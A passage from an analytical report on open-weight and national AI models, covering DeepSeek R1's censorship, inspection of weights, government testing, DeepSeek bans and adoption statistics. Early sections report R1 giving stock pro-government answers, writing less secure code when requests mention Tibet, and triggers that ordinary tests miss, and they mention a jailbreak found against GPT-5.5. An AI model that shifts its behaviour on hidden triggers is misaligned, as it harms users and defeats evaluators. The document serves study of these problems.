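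The researchers then had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about China was poorly suited to this because OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83 per cent of them. Many asked for something harmful and merely mentioned China. So the team discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and gave the rest to R1. This left about 10,030 questions that R1 censored and the other models did not.

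R1 usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the censored questions it skipped the reasoning, giving a stock answer in favour of the Chinese government's position in 97 per cent of cases and refusing to answer in the other 3 per cent. R1 did this even on a private machine with no connection to DeepSeek, so a company that downloads R1 avoids the filters but keeps this behaviour. The team kept only questions that R1 censored, so the 10,030 questions cannot show how often R1 censors an ordinary user.

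*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave ten models requests that were identical except for whether the activity concerned China, a foreign country or a fictional one. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the activity concerned China. They refused requests to mobilise people more often, even if the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The experiments could not show whether the refusals came from the weights or the services around them, but the same gap appeared among open-weight models. The source matters because a filter affects only the provider's own customers, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy.

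### Looking inside the weights

A programmer who suspects that an ordinary app blocks the word "Tibet" may be able to settle the matter by searching the app's source code for the word. A model's weights can't be searched this way because they are a very long list of numbers, none of which stands for a rule or a word. Each behaviour comes from a great many numbers acting together, and those same numbers also contribute to many other behaviours.

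Researchers with the weights can still find patterns in a model's internal activity and test how they affect its answers, which they could not do with only an API. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a tool that compares two models' internal activity and lists the patterns found in only one of them. In both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the researchers found a pattern linked to agreement with the Chinese government. They then tested its effect on the models' answers to 30 neutral questions, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989.

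But these patterns are much harder to read than a program. The one in Qwen3 is listed as number 114,563, and people have to work out what each pattern means. Thirty questions is also a small sample, and finding one pattern for a known behaviour does not rule out other patterns that nobody has looked for.

Anyone who finds where a behaviour is located in a model can try to remove it, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Naseh and colleagues got R1 to answer about 98 per cent of the censored questions with a specially designed prompt. Other groups have removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship and report that the model then answers without refusing and keeps nearly all of its benchmark performance. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's agency for psychological defence (MPF), reports tests in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the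 Communist Party's guidance of opinion. These findings may be compatible, because it is easy to see whether a model has stopped refusing but harder to judge whether its new answers are still slanted.

### Behaviour that tests miss

A test covers only the inputs the tester thinks to try. The American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write code and counted how often the code had security flaws. The rate was 19 per cent when the request had no political content and 27.2 per cent when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, according to SecurityBrief UK. Western models did not show the same effect. In about 45 per cent of tests involving Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 planned the code in detail and then refused to write it. CrowdStrike used the raw weights for these tests, so DeepSeek's filters could not have caused the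 refusals.

An ordinary test of R1's programming would have found security flaws in 19 per cent of its programs. A tester would need about 410 programs written with a trigger phrase and 410 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 27.2 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Testing a thousand phrases would take more than 400,000 programs, and ruling out false alarms would take more. CrowdStrike found the effect because it already suspected that Chinese political subjects would matter. A developer who wanted to hide a behaviour could choose a trigger that no outsider had reason to suspect.

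The results also apply only to the exact model that CrowdStrike tested. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that a smaller model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate it) often had even stronger biases. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change. So the Canton of Ticino cannot rely on tests of Apertus alone to learn how its fine-tuned translation model behaves.

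### What only the training data can show

CrowdStrike could only guess why R1 wrote worse code for Tibet. It thought DeepSeek probably hadn't deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Training R1 to follow the party's values may have given it negative associations with certain words, which affected its programming, according to Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*. A researcher with the data from that stage of training could remove the examples that mention Tibet, repeat the training and see whether the effect disappeared. DeepSeek has not published that data, so the explanation remains untested.

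DeepSeek describes parts of its training. It says that some of the web pages it collected for its V3 model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of the first stage of training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek does not make clear whether it collected material such as e-books itself or took it from existing datasets. An author cannot find out from these disclosures or from the weights whether DeepSeek used her novel.

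A novelist could prompt the model with her opening lines. If it reproduced the lines that follow, that would be strong evidence that the novel was in the training data, but she would learn very little if it didn't, because a developer can train a model not to recite its training text, as the Swiss team did with Apertus. An outsider with only the weights might wrongly conclude that passages the model had seen many times were never in the data.

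With Apertus, the novelist can use the team's published scripts to rebuild the training collection and search it for her book. A newspaper can check in the same way whether the team respected its request to keep crawlers out, and a person can look for their home address. This takes computing skill and a lot of storage, so most people would need a university or a campaign group to do it for them. The team also published copies of the model from different points in training. If a bias appears in one copy but not in the copy before it, the text used for training between the two is the obvious place to look for the cause.

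Outsiders can therefore check for copyright and personal data problems, and study the causes of a model's behaviour, much better with a fully open model than with an open-weight one. Most national developers that publish weights, including SK Telecom, do not make this level of inspection possible.

### Inspection without publication

Governments can test a model that the public cannot download. UK AISI examined OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, and its experts found a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then improved its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The US government wanted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 to allow time to assess the model's capabilities, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026)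 report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

This kind of testing can cover the most capable models, most of which are closed. It can also happen before release, when the developer can still fix a fault for every future user.

Privileged testers may get access that neither customers nor downloaders have. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested versions of the American models Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer filters switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. To measure safeguards, it tested the public versions of the American models with their filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, since a user who hosts GLM-5.2 gets no filters with it. This is a fair comparison of what people would actually use, but it is weaker evidence of how well each company had trained its model to refuse.

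When testing is private, everyone else has to trust the tester and the developer. OpenAI supplied the requests for the jailbreak test, and outsiders cannot rerun it with their own. A government institute may also skip questions that matter little to its government. The British institute, for example, has no obvious reason to test how GPT-5.5 treats Romansh speakers. Because R1's weights are public, CrowdStrike could ask the model about Tibet without DeepSeek's permission, which DeepSeek would have had little reason to give.

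Private access could, however, reveal things that weights alone do not. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published its Llama 4 weights without any public assessment against its own safety framework, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had followed it. An inspector with legal powers could ask to see the records. Researchers can also send their code to the developer, which runs it on its own machines and returns only the results. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for such arrangements.

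A national developer can combine several kinds of outside review. It could let its country's AI institute test a model for a few months, fix the problems the institute finds, and then publish the weights for everyone else to examine. If part of the training data is under copyright, the developer could let accredited researchers search it in a secure room, as many statistics offices do with census records. South Korea could offer this for the text it plans to buy for its frontier programme. A novelist could then ask a researcher whether the text includes her book, though she could not check the answer herself.

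## Whether public inspection leads to trust and adoption

Supporters of open models expect public inspection to attract users as well as find faults. "Openness builds trust, and trust drives adoption," says Anni Lai of Futurewei, Huawei's US research company, in a study she co-wrote, *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a Swiss hospital is deciding whether to use Apertus. Lai's argument holds only if publishing the model lets outsiders inspect it and people with the right skills do so. The hospital must then hear about their findings and believe them. The findings must be favorable enough to raise its trust in the model, and that trust must affect its choice, alongside the price, the quality of the answers and the model's command of German.

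### Who inspects, and who hears about it

Publishing a model allows outsiders to inspect it, and government institutes, universities and security companies have all run their own tests on Chinese open-weight models. National models get much less of this attention, partly because testers tend to follow popularity. Millions of Americans had downloaded DeepSeek's app in early 2025 (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*), and CAISI did not publish its comparison of DeepSeek's models until that September. In this case adoption led to inspection. Inspectors tend to pass over little-known national models that need inspection to attract users.

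There is less evidence that findings from public inspection reach the people who use a model. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party point out in a joint report (2026) that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without saying where it came from. A traveller who rebooks a flight through a chatbot can't look up an audit of the underlying model if she doesn't know which model it is.

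A sceptical engineer who hears about the findings can use the published weights to rerun the tests, but a hospital manager will probably decide whether to believe the findings by judging the tester. The manager may have doubts because CAISI is an American agency that reports on Chinese competitors, CrowdStrike sells security products, and Artificialy designed the benchmark on which its own translation tool did well.

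Inspection may also uncover faults. By publishing R1's weights, DeepSeek made it easier for outsiders to show that the model repeats government positions and writes less secure code when a request mentions Tibet. A developer that keeps its weights private avoids some of this scrutiny, so a careless buyer may prefer its model because fewer of its faults are known. A more careful buyer may trust a developer for being willing to let others look, but the developer would get that benefit even if nobody inspected the model.

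### What people say they value

In May and June 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, ran the survey behind the study. One question was "What benefits does open source offer to Sovereign AI efforts?" The 223 people who answered could choose up to three of six benefits. The table shows the percentage who chose each.

| Benefit | All | United States | Europe | Asia-Pacific |
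|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and auditability | 69 | 55 | 80 | 76 |
| Security and trust | 60 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| Faster innovation | 41 | 44 | 36 | 44 |
| Vendor independence | 41 | 43 | 47 | 32 |
| Ecosystem building | 38 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| Cost savings | 21 | 20 | 27 | 17 |

Respondents chose an average of 2.7 benefits each, so each benefit would have scored about 45 per cent if they had picked at random. Transparency scored well above that, so respondents do associate it with open source. But the question assumes that open source has benefits, and it covers software as well as AI models. It was also about sovereign AI in general, not what respondents' own organisations have bought. Respondents could tick "transparency and auditability" without having read an audit or chosen a model because of one. "Security and trust" was a separate option, so the answers don't show whether respondents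 think transparency produces trust.

The sample probably favours open source. The Linux Foundation advertised the survey to its own subscribers, members and partner communities and on social media, and hired a commercial panel provider to reduce the bias. Of the 233 respondents it analysed, 42 per cent worked in information technology. Europeans made up 31 per cent, or about 72 people, so the 80 per cent figure represents fewer than 60 people. The samples weren't random, though the 25-point gap between Europe and the United States would be too big to be chance if they were.

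The Linux Foundation and Futurewei also have an interest in the result, since both promote open source. But Gerosa and colleagues make the raw data available, so readers can at least check the percentages.

People's stated values may not match their choices. Cost savings came last in the survey, but the House committees found that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees took evidence from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Both results may be right, because a manager can believe that transparency matters for her country's independence and still choose a model for her own company by its price. For a national developer that hopes publishing will attract users, the companies' choices are a better guide than the survey.

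### Trust in the model, the developer and the state

Trusting an AI model can mean believing that it gives good answers, that the company behind it keeps its promises, or that the company's government will not interfere. Inspection is most useful for judging the answers. A hospital, for example, can test how often Apertus mistranslates a dosage, and others can repeat the test.

Trust in a developer depends on its conduct, and model weights are only weak evidence of how it behaves. Days after DeepSeek launched R1, security analysts found one of its databases open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. Nobody could have found this by studying R1's weights. A fully open release can reveal more, such as whether the Swiss team kept its promise to respect websites' wishes about AI crawlers.

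Trust in a state depends on its laws and on what its government may do later. NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, explains its concerns in *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025). A 2017 Chinese law requires every company to support national intelligence work. Since 2021, manufacturers have also had to report security flaws in their products to a Chinese ministry within two days, and may not tell foreign organisations about them. NÚKIB concludes that the legal environment affects how far anyone can trust a company operating there, whatever the company's intentions.

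Distrust of the United States also concerns what it might do later. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios offered other countries American-built AI infrastructure that they would own. But several people asked whether the United States was "a trustworthy and predictable partner", according to Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*. They could not have learned from testing whether Washington would later withhold chips or switch off a model.

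A buyer may trust a model without trusting the people behind it, or trust the people but not the model. Abu Dhabi's G42 built K2-Think on Alibaba's Qwen, which required confidence in the model but not necessarily in Alibaba or the Chinese government. Liip, the Zurich agency that tested Apertus, had no evident reason to distrust the Swiss universities that developed it, but decided the model was not ready for its clients.

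Published weights can also lead to adoption without much trust in the developer or its state, because a company that runs Qwen on its own machines only needs to be satisfied with the model. That advantage comes from control over the model, so it would apply even if nobody had inspected the weights.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek is a useful test of the argument because people can use the same model through the company's app and API or run the published weights elsewhere.

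Governments restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025 even though anyone could examine the weights of its R1 model. Fortune (2025) reported that Italy blocked DeepSeek from processing its users' data and that South Korean ministries and police blocked it on their computers. The app also disappeared from Apple's South Korean store. Australia ordered government departments to remove DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services", according to Tech.co's *Which Countries Have Banned DeepSeek Already?*

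In February 2025, India's finance ministry asked its employees to avoid using ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work, to protect confidential documents (Claims Journal, 2025). Although DeepSeek had published its models' weights and OpenAI had kept those of ChatGPT's models secret, the ministry treated the two services alike because both would receive the text that its staff entered.

Meanwhile, other organisations were running DeepSeek's weights. Microsoft does not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, and its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that he was worried about data going to China and about propaganda, according to Alper of Reuters. Yet Microsoft had offered R1 on its own cloud service earlier that year, according to Dataconomy (2025). The Pentagon blocked DeepSeek's website in January 2025, but its staff could still use a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an authorised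 platform that does not connect directly to Chinese servers, according to Kowatek's *DeepSeek*, which cites Bloomberg.

NÚKIB made this distinction in its July 2025 warning. It rated the threat from DeepSeek's app, website and API as high for critical infrastructure and other important systems. It exempted DeepSeek's open-source models if their entire source code is public and open to analysis and they run locally with no way of contacting DeepSeek's servers.

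So the Czech agency, NÚKIB, did ask for the possibility of inspection as well as control of the data, but it did not ask whether anyone had inspected the models or what they had found. It may not have applied its condition strictly either, since DeepSeek keeps its training data private, and Schneier considers that data a model's real source code. NÚKIB also criticised DeepSeek's censorship, much of which remains in a local copy, but as a point "beyond the justification for this warning". The agency was evidently more concerned about where the data went.

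The American rules have since become stricter, as the table shows.

| Who acted | Date | What the decision restricts | DeepSeek's weights on other computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | January 2025 | DeepSeek's website | Available through Ask Sage |
| Australia, for government devices | February 2025 | DeepSeek's products, applications and web services | Unclear |
| NÚKIB | July 2025 | App, website and API | Exempt if isolated and open to analysis |
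| US Congress, for the Pentagon and its contractors | December 2025 | Any AI that DeepSeek or its parent company developed | Banned, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS), for civilian agencies | July 2026, published in October | DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built with them | Apparently banned, with exceptions on request |

The law Congress passed defines the banned systems partly by who developed them, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that waivers are available case by case for purposes such as scientific research. A contractor that ran DeepSeek's weights on an isolated machine and proved that they send no data out would still need a waiver to use them for the Pentagon. The DHS order extends to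 "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

The reasons DHS gave apply more to the app than to an isolated copy of the model. Farrell reports that the department warned of tracking and of sensitive data going to China, and Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, also lists possible malware. The House committees argue that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, a concern that does apply to a local copy. CrowdStrike's experiment with Tibet gives this argument some support.

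If the committees are right, passing an inspection cannot fully clear a model for buyers who distrust its developer, so inspection would be least persuasive to the buyers who most need it. Private companies may follow the government's lead. Experts expect the federal ban to affect which models software firms and cloud providers choose, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026).

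These cases can't fully show whether users wanted control of their data or the ability to inspect the model, because users can rarely host a model unless its developer has published it. Those who hosted R1 may have valued both. But the bans on the app and API show that being open to inspection was not enough to ensure adoption, and the widespread use of closed American models shows that adoption doesn't require it.

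### Open models with few users

If trust drives adoption, Apertus should do very well, because outsiders can examine almost all of it and respected universities built it with public money. Its team knows of about 70 outside deployments. The true number may be higher, but it is probably small compared with the use of leading Chinese models. The House committees say that companies across the American economy already use those models, although their developers reveal much less about how they trained them.

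Liip held back from using Apertus for clients because the agency's tests gave it good reason to, not because it distrusted the model. Those tests were an example of public inspection working as intended.

Apertus is more open than the best Chinese models but lower in quality, so comparing their popularity can't isolate the effect of openness. A fairer test would compare two models of about equal quality. The canton of Ticino's choice comes close to such a test. The larger Apertus model and Meta's Llama Scout scored about the same on Artificialy's benchmark before fine-tuning, and the canton chose Apertus partly for its openness about training data and code. AI Singapore chose Apertus for a similar reason.

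Two buyers are a small sample, but their choices suggest that transparency can determine which model a buyer chooses when several are good enough for the job. Few national models are good enough outside translation and the languages that large developers neglect.

### Inspection through experts and public buyers

Supporters can reply that ordinary users never needed to inspect models themselves. Few people read a safety report before taking a lift, because they rely on inspectors and on building owners who have to act on the findings. Similarly, a few experts could examine an AI model and everyone else could follow their advice.

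In the Czech Republic, the science faculty of Charles University banned DeepSeek's products on university devices and copied the exemption for local models almost word for word from NÚKIB, the national cybersecurity agency. Masaryk University's security team, CSIRT-MU, passed on the same warning and exemption in its *Warning*. In Australia, the broadcaster ABC, the postal service and the national broadband company banned DeepSeek internally although the government's order did not apply to them. ABC told its staff it had assessed the risks and agreed with the directive, Tech.co reports.

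These institutions followed expert judgement, but the experts had not based it on published weights. NÚKIB relied on Chinese law, intelligence from its partners and an analysis of DeepSeek's mobile app. It found outdated encryption and weak protection against interception, although DeepSeek had not published the app's source code. The Czech case is good evidence that people follow experts, but much weaker evidence that experts need a developer to publish its model.

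Microsoft is a better example for supporters of open weights. Smith told the Senate that the company had analysed R1 and changed it "to remove the harmful side effects", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*. Microsoft could not have done this with only API access. A bank that uses the modified R1 on Microsoft's cloud has to trust Microsoft, with which it may already have a contract, but does not have to judge DeepSeek. Publishing the weights helped DeepSeek's model reach such customers because a company they trusted could examine and repair it first. Artificialy does similar work on a smaller scale, testing and adapting Apertus for its clients.

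National developers could use this by focusing on the companies and agencies that choose models for many others. One cloud host or hospital network that has tested a model thoroughly may bring it more users than any public campaign about transparency. The model would still have to do well in their tests.

Governments can also make inspection a condition of buying. A ministry could require suppliers to let an independent laboratory test the weights and search the training data for personal information. Suppliers that wanted the contract would have to agree, whether or not the public cared about audits. The Czech exemption already works a little like this, because it only lets public bodies use DeepSeek models that others can analyse.

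A developer could meet such a condition by giving the laboratory private access, and that may be enough for a buyer as large as the US government. A Swiss canton or a Portuguese school district has much less influence over developers. If the model is public, a small buyer can have it tested without asking the developer, share the cost with other buyers, and use results they have already published.

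## Why Chinese companies release weights and what followed

Most of the open-weight models that developers build on come from Chinese companies. No government requires these companies to publish weights, and they disclose little about their training. A national developer could hope for the same success if users choose these models because anyone can inspect them, but publishing weights will help a national model much less if users choose them for quality, price or variety.

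### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta made open-weight language models popular when it released Llama in 2023. Mistral led for a while, and its models were the basis for 57 per cent of the new adaptations uploaded to Hugging Face in December 2023 (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). Meta overtook Mistral in 2024 with Llama 3. That September, Alibaba released Qwen 2.5, which began to draw developers away from both.

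DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and its licence lets anyone copy and broadly reuse it, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Other Chinese companies soon followed. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- or ninefold, according to Hugging Face (2026).

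Over the same months, Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August in Lambert and Brand's data. The true August figure was probably slightly above zero, because OpenRouter gave them data only on the ten most-used open models each month.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said that, with 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model in the world (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model*). In Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5 (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, together with tools for running the model efficiently (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). In November it published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro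 (People's Daily, 2026, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*).

### What the companies gain

A shortage of computers may be one reason for Moonshot to release K3's weights, though the company did not respond when Krywko asked for comment. Within days of launching K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected hosting companies such as Databricks to offer K3 once they had the weights, so the model would run on chips that other companies had bought. Chan says Chinese laboratories talk about their limited computing "all the time", and US controls on chip exports since 2022 have tightened that limit.

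Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would invest at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers would invest less than $40 billion, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China. Bank of America put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. But a shortage of chips can't fully explain why Chinese companies release weights, as Chan also says. Meta had plenty of chips when it published Llama.

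Publishing also helps a young company get noticed. Luong argues that popular open models have helped new Chinese laboratories attract staff, investors and customers. She cites MiniMax, whose share price doubled on the day it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made the point about staff in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, saying that the company lost little by publishing and that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work. No published hiring figures show how many engineers came for this reason.

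Alibaba has a more ordinary commercial reason to release weights. It sells cloud computing, and a company that fine-tunes a free Qwen model still needs machines to run it on, which Alibaba can rent out. Alibaba gains from rivals' models too. When Moonshot published K3, Alibaba's cloud unit announced that its own Zhenwu M890 chips could run it. Cloud sales explain Alibaba's releases much better than Moonshot's, because Moonshot had too few computers even for its own subscribers, though it can keep selling its API and subscriptions after other hosts offer the same model.

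The theory that Chinese companies release weights to push down their rivals' prices fits some releases better than others. The Centre for Future Generations attributes this motive to Meta, which it thinks wanted to make AI a cheap commodity to undercut companies that sell closed models. Some Chinese prices fit the theory. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, cost $4.81.

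K3 does not fit this explanation well. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, that averages $6 per million, 50% more than OpenAI now charges for GPT-6.1 Sol. Moonshot raised its price once it had a model that customers would pay more for, as most businesses would. Luong also gives a simpler reason for the earlier low prices, which is that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software.

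Publishing weights also wins foreign customers who would never send their data to a Chinese API. DeepSeek reached Microsoft's cloud customers only because R1's weights were public, and Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots. However, it is hard to tell from customers' choices whether the companies planned this. Chinese manufacturers have less reason to distrust a Chinese supplier, but they also like to adapt models themselves. The display maker BOE built a model for its factories from Chinese open models and its own production data.

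### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government's support for open-source AI is much older than R1. Luong traces it from the 2017 national AI plan, which encouraged open-source platforms, through the 2021 five-year plan to the "AI+ Initiative" of August 2025, which set targets for using AI in industry, science and public services. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing".

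This support made publishing cheaper and politically safe, but its timing suggests that it was not the deciding factor. Baidu and MiniMax both favoured closed models while these policies were in force, and turned to open releases around the time of R1's success. A competitor's example probably influenced them more than the plans did. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes a similar shift, in which leading Chinese companies came to treat open source as part of their long-term strategy.

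The state also has goals that do little for the companies. Its planners hope AI will raise productivity as growth slows and the population ages, and make Chinese firms less dependent on foreign technology. Luong adds that factories using AI generate data that can improve later models. One factory in Guangdong, for example, uses camera data and AI to inspect its products, and saves more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. But if BOE runs downloaded weights on its own machines, its production data stays with BOE. Chinese manufacturing may gain a great deal from this use of the weights, but Alibaba or DeepSeek gains nothing unless BOE shares the data or buys something else from them.

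Beijing and the companies both favor releasing weights, but for different reasons, so their interests could diverge. A company that publishes because it lacks chips may stop once it has enough. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adapted to necessity.

### How many people use the models

People measure the popularity of Chinese models in several ways. Lambert and Brand track downloads of about 1,500 language models, while Hugging Face counts downloads of every kind of model on its site. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report on derivatives, which are models that developers have adapted from other models. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a study of South Korea by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) studies which models researchers choose for their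 papers.

| Measure | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | China 1.15 billion, US 723 million, Europe 163 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads of all models on Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | 41% Chinese | Hugging Face |
| Derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face | Total by summer 2026 | 151,448, or 4.7 times as many as for Llama | Constellation Research |
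| New models by South Korean developers | January to August 2026 | 49.3% built on Chinese models, 35.9% on US ones, 14.9% on Korean ones | Ma |
| Tokens that Chinese models handled on OpenRouter | 9–15 November 2026 | 119.1 trillion | People's Daily |
| Open-weight models in papers that use one model family | Papers up to 2026 | 60.5% Chinese | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |

Like the figure for Apertus, these download counts don't include repeated use of a saved copy. Automated software tests also inflate them, most of all for small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

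Lambert and Brand try to correct for size with a score they call the Relative Adoption Metric. For a model *m* that came out *t* days ago, in size class *b*, it is:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

D is the model's downloads so far, and C₁₀ is the number that the tenth most-downloaded model in its class had at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, when C₁₀ for its class was 24,000, so it scored about 7. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after six months, and DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached 1. By this measure a few American models are doing very well. But the score also depends on the competition, and few popular models are as big as gpt-oss-120b, so its C₁₀ was low.

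China's industry ministry puts downloads at more than 10 billion worldwide, according to People's Daily. That is nearly nine times Lambert and Brand's count. The ministry may include other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, and other kinds of model, but the newspaper does not explain how the downloads were counted. The State Council's information office also gave a high count of releases, claiming 1,509 open Chinese models in July 2025. The research group Epoch AI counted 337 by the end of that year, against 622 American ones. Some counts treat every fine-tuned version as a new model, which may explain much of the difference.

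Many derivatives probably have few users, since about half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. The count also leaves out private versions, such as the Canton of Ticino's translation model. The result can also depend on the model sizes compared. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) draws on a Hugging Face leaderboard where developers had entered 207 models built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 55 on its Llama counterpart. In the 7-to-8-billion class, Llama led 287 to 33.

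The OpenRouter figures measure actual use. Chinese models handled about 60 per cent of the tokens that American companies sent through the marketplace in July 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. One estimate for the year before was under 10 per cent. But the 119 trillion tokens that Chinese models handled on OpenRouter in a week equal only about 3 per cent of a week's token use inside China, based on the People's Daily figure of more than 500 trillion a day. OpenRouter also offers closed models, so the Chinese share is not the same as the open-weight share.

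The weekly totals in the Chinese press also need careful reading. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives a total of 172 trillion tokens for the week of 5–11 October, with 86.74 trillion for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones. The remaining 66 trillion is far too many to come from other countries' models. The Chinese total also rose by 51 per cent in a week when overall use rose by less than 4 per cent. The newspapers probably add up only the models near the top of OpenRouter's ranking, so a country's total jumps when one of its models enters that group.

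Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue, because a cheap model can become very popular without earning its developer much. Anthropic handles about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but receives roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). Customers seem to send large amounts of routine work to cheap open models and pay much more per token for the hardest jobs.

### How Chinese developers differ from national ones

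SK Telecom's A.X K2 is one of the largest national models, with 688 billion parameters. Its developers planned the main stage of training around 512 Nvidia B200 chips running for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Renting those chips for that long would cost about $6 million at the price South Korea's science ministry uses. Kimi K3 is four times as large, but Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train K3, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation.

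| | Chinese companies | National developers |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Investors, customers and parent companies, with some state support | Public money or computing time, sometimes alongside a company's own |
| Size | From under 1 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters | Mostly under 70 billion |
| Price | Weights free, API access often cheap but not for K3 | Weights free, and some free public access |
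| Main purpose | Customers, reputation and investment | National control, local languages and domestic industry |
| Training data | Little published | Nearly everything for Apertus, a general description for A.X K1 |

The weights are free in both columns, so price matters only when somebody runs the model. Popularity then helps the Chinese developers, because a host of GLM 5.3 Flash can spread the cost of its chips over more customers than a host of Apertus can.

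Alibaba also offers a wider range of models than the Swiss team. Its Qwen3 family includes 66, the smallest with well under a billion parameters, so a developer can find one that fits a laptop, a factory camera or a data centre. The Swiss team began with two sizes and took ten months to produce version 1.5. Hugging Face reports that developers' interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, and laboratories with frequent releases gain ground on those with infrequent ones. Few public budgets would pay for a new model every few weeks.

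National AI developers aim to serve users at home, but South Korean developers built on Chinese models more than three times as often as on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2 per cent in 2023. Qwen alone was the base for 46.8 per cent of their new models, compared with 9.3 per cent for LG's EXAONE. Hugging Face finds that people mostly use models in the regions where they were developed. Both findings can be true if Koreans use Korean models more than foreigners do but still less than Qwen. South Korea's ministry had wanted domestic models to be the foundation for domestic products, but most of these developers do not build on them.

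### Why people chose Chinese models

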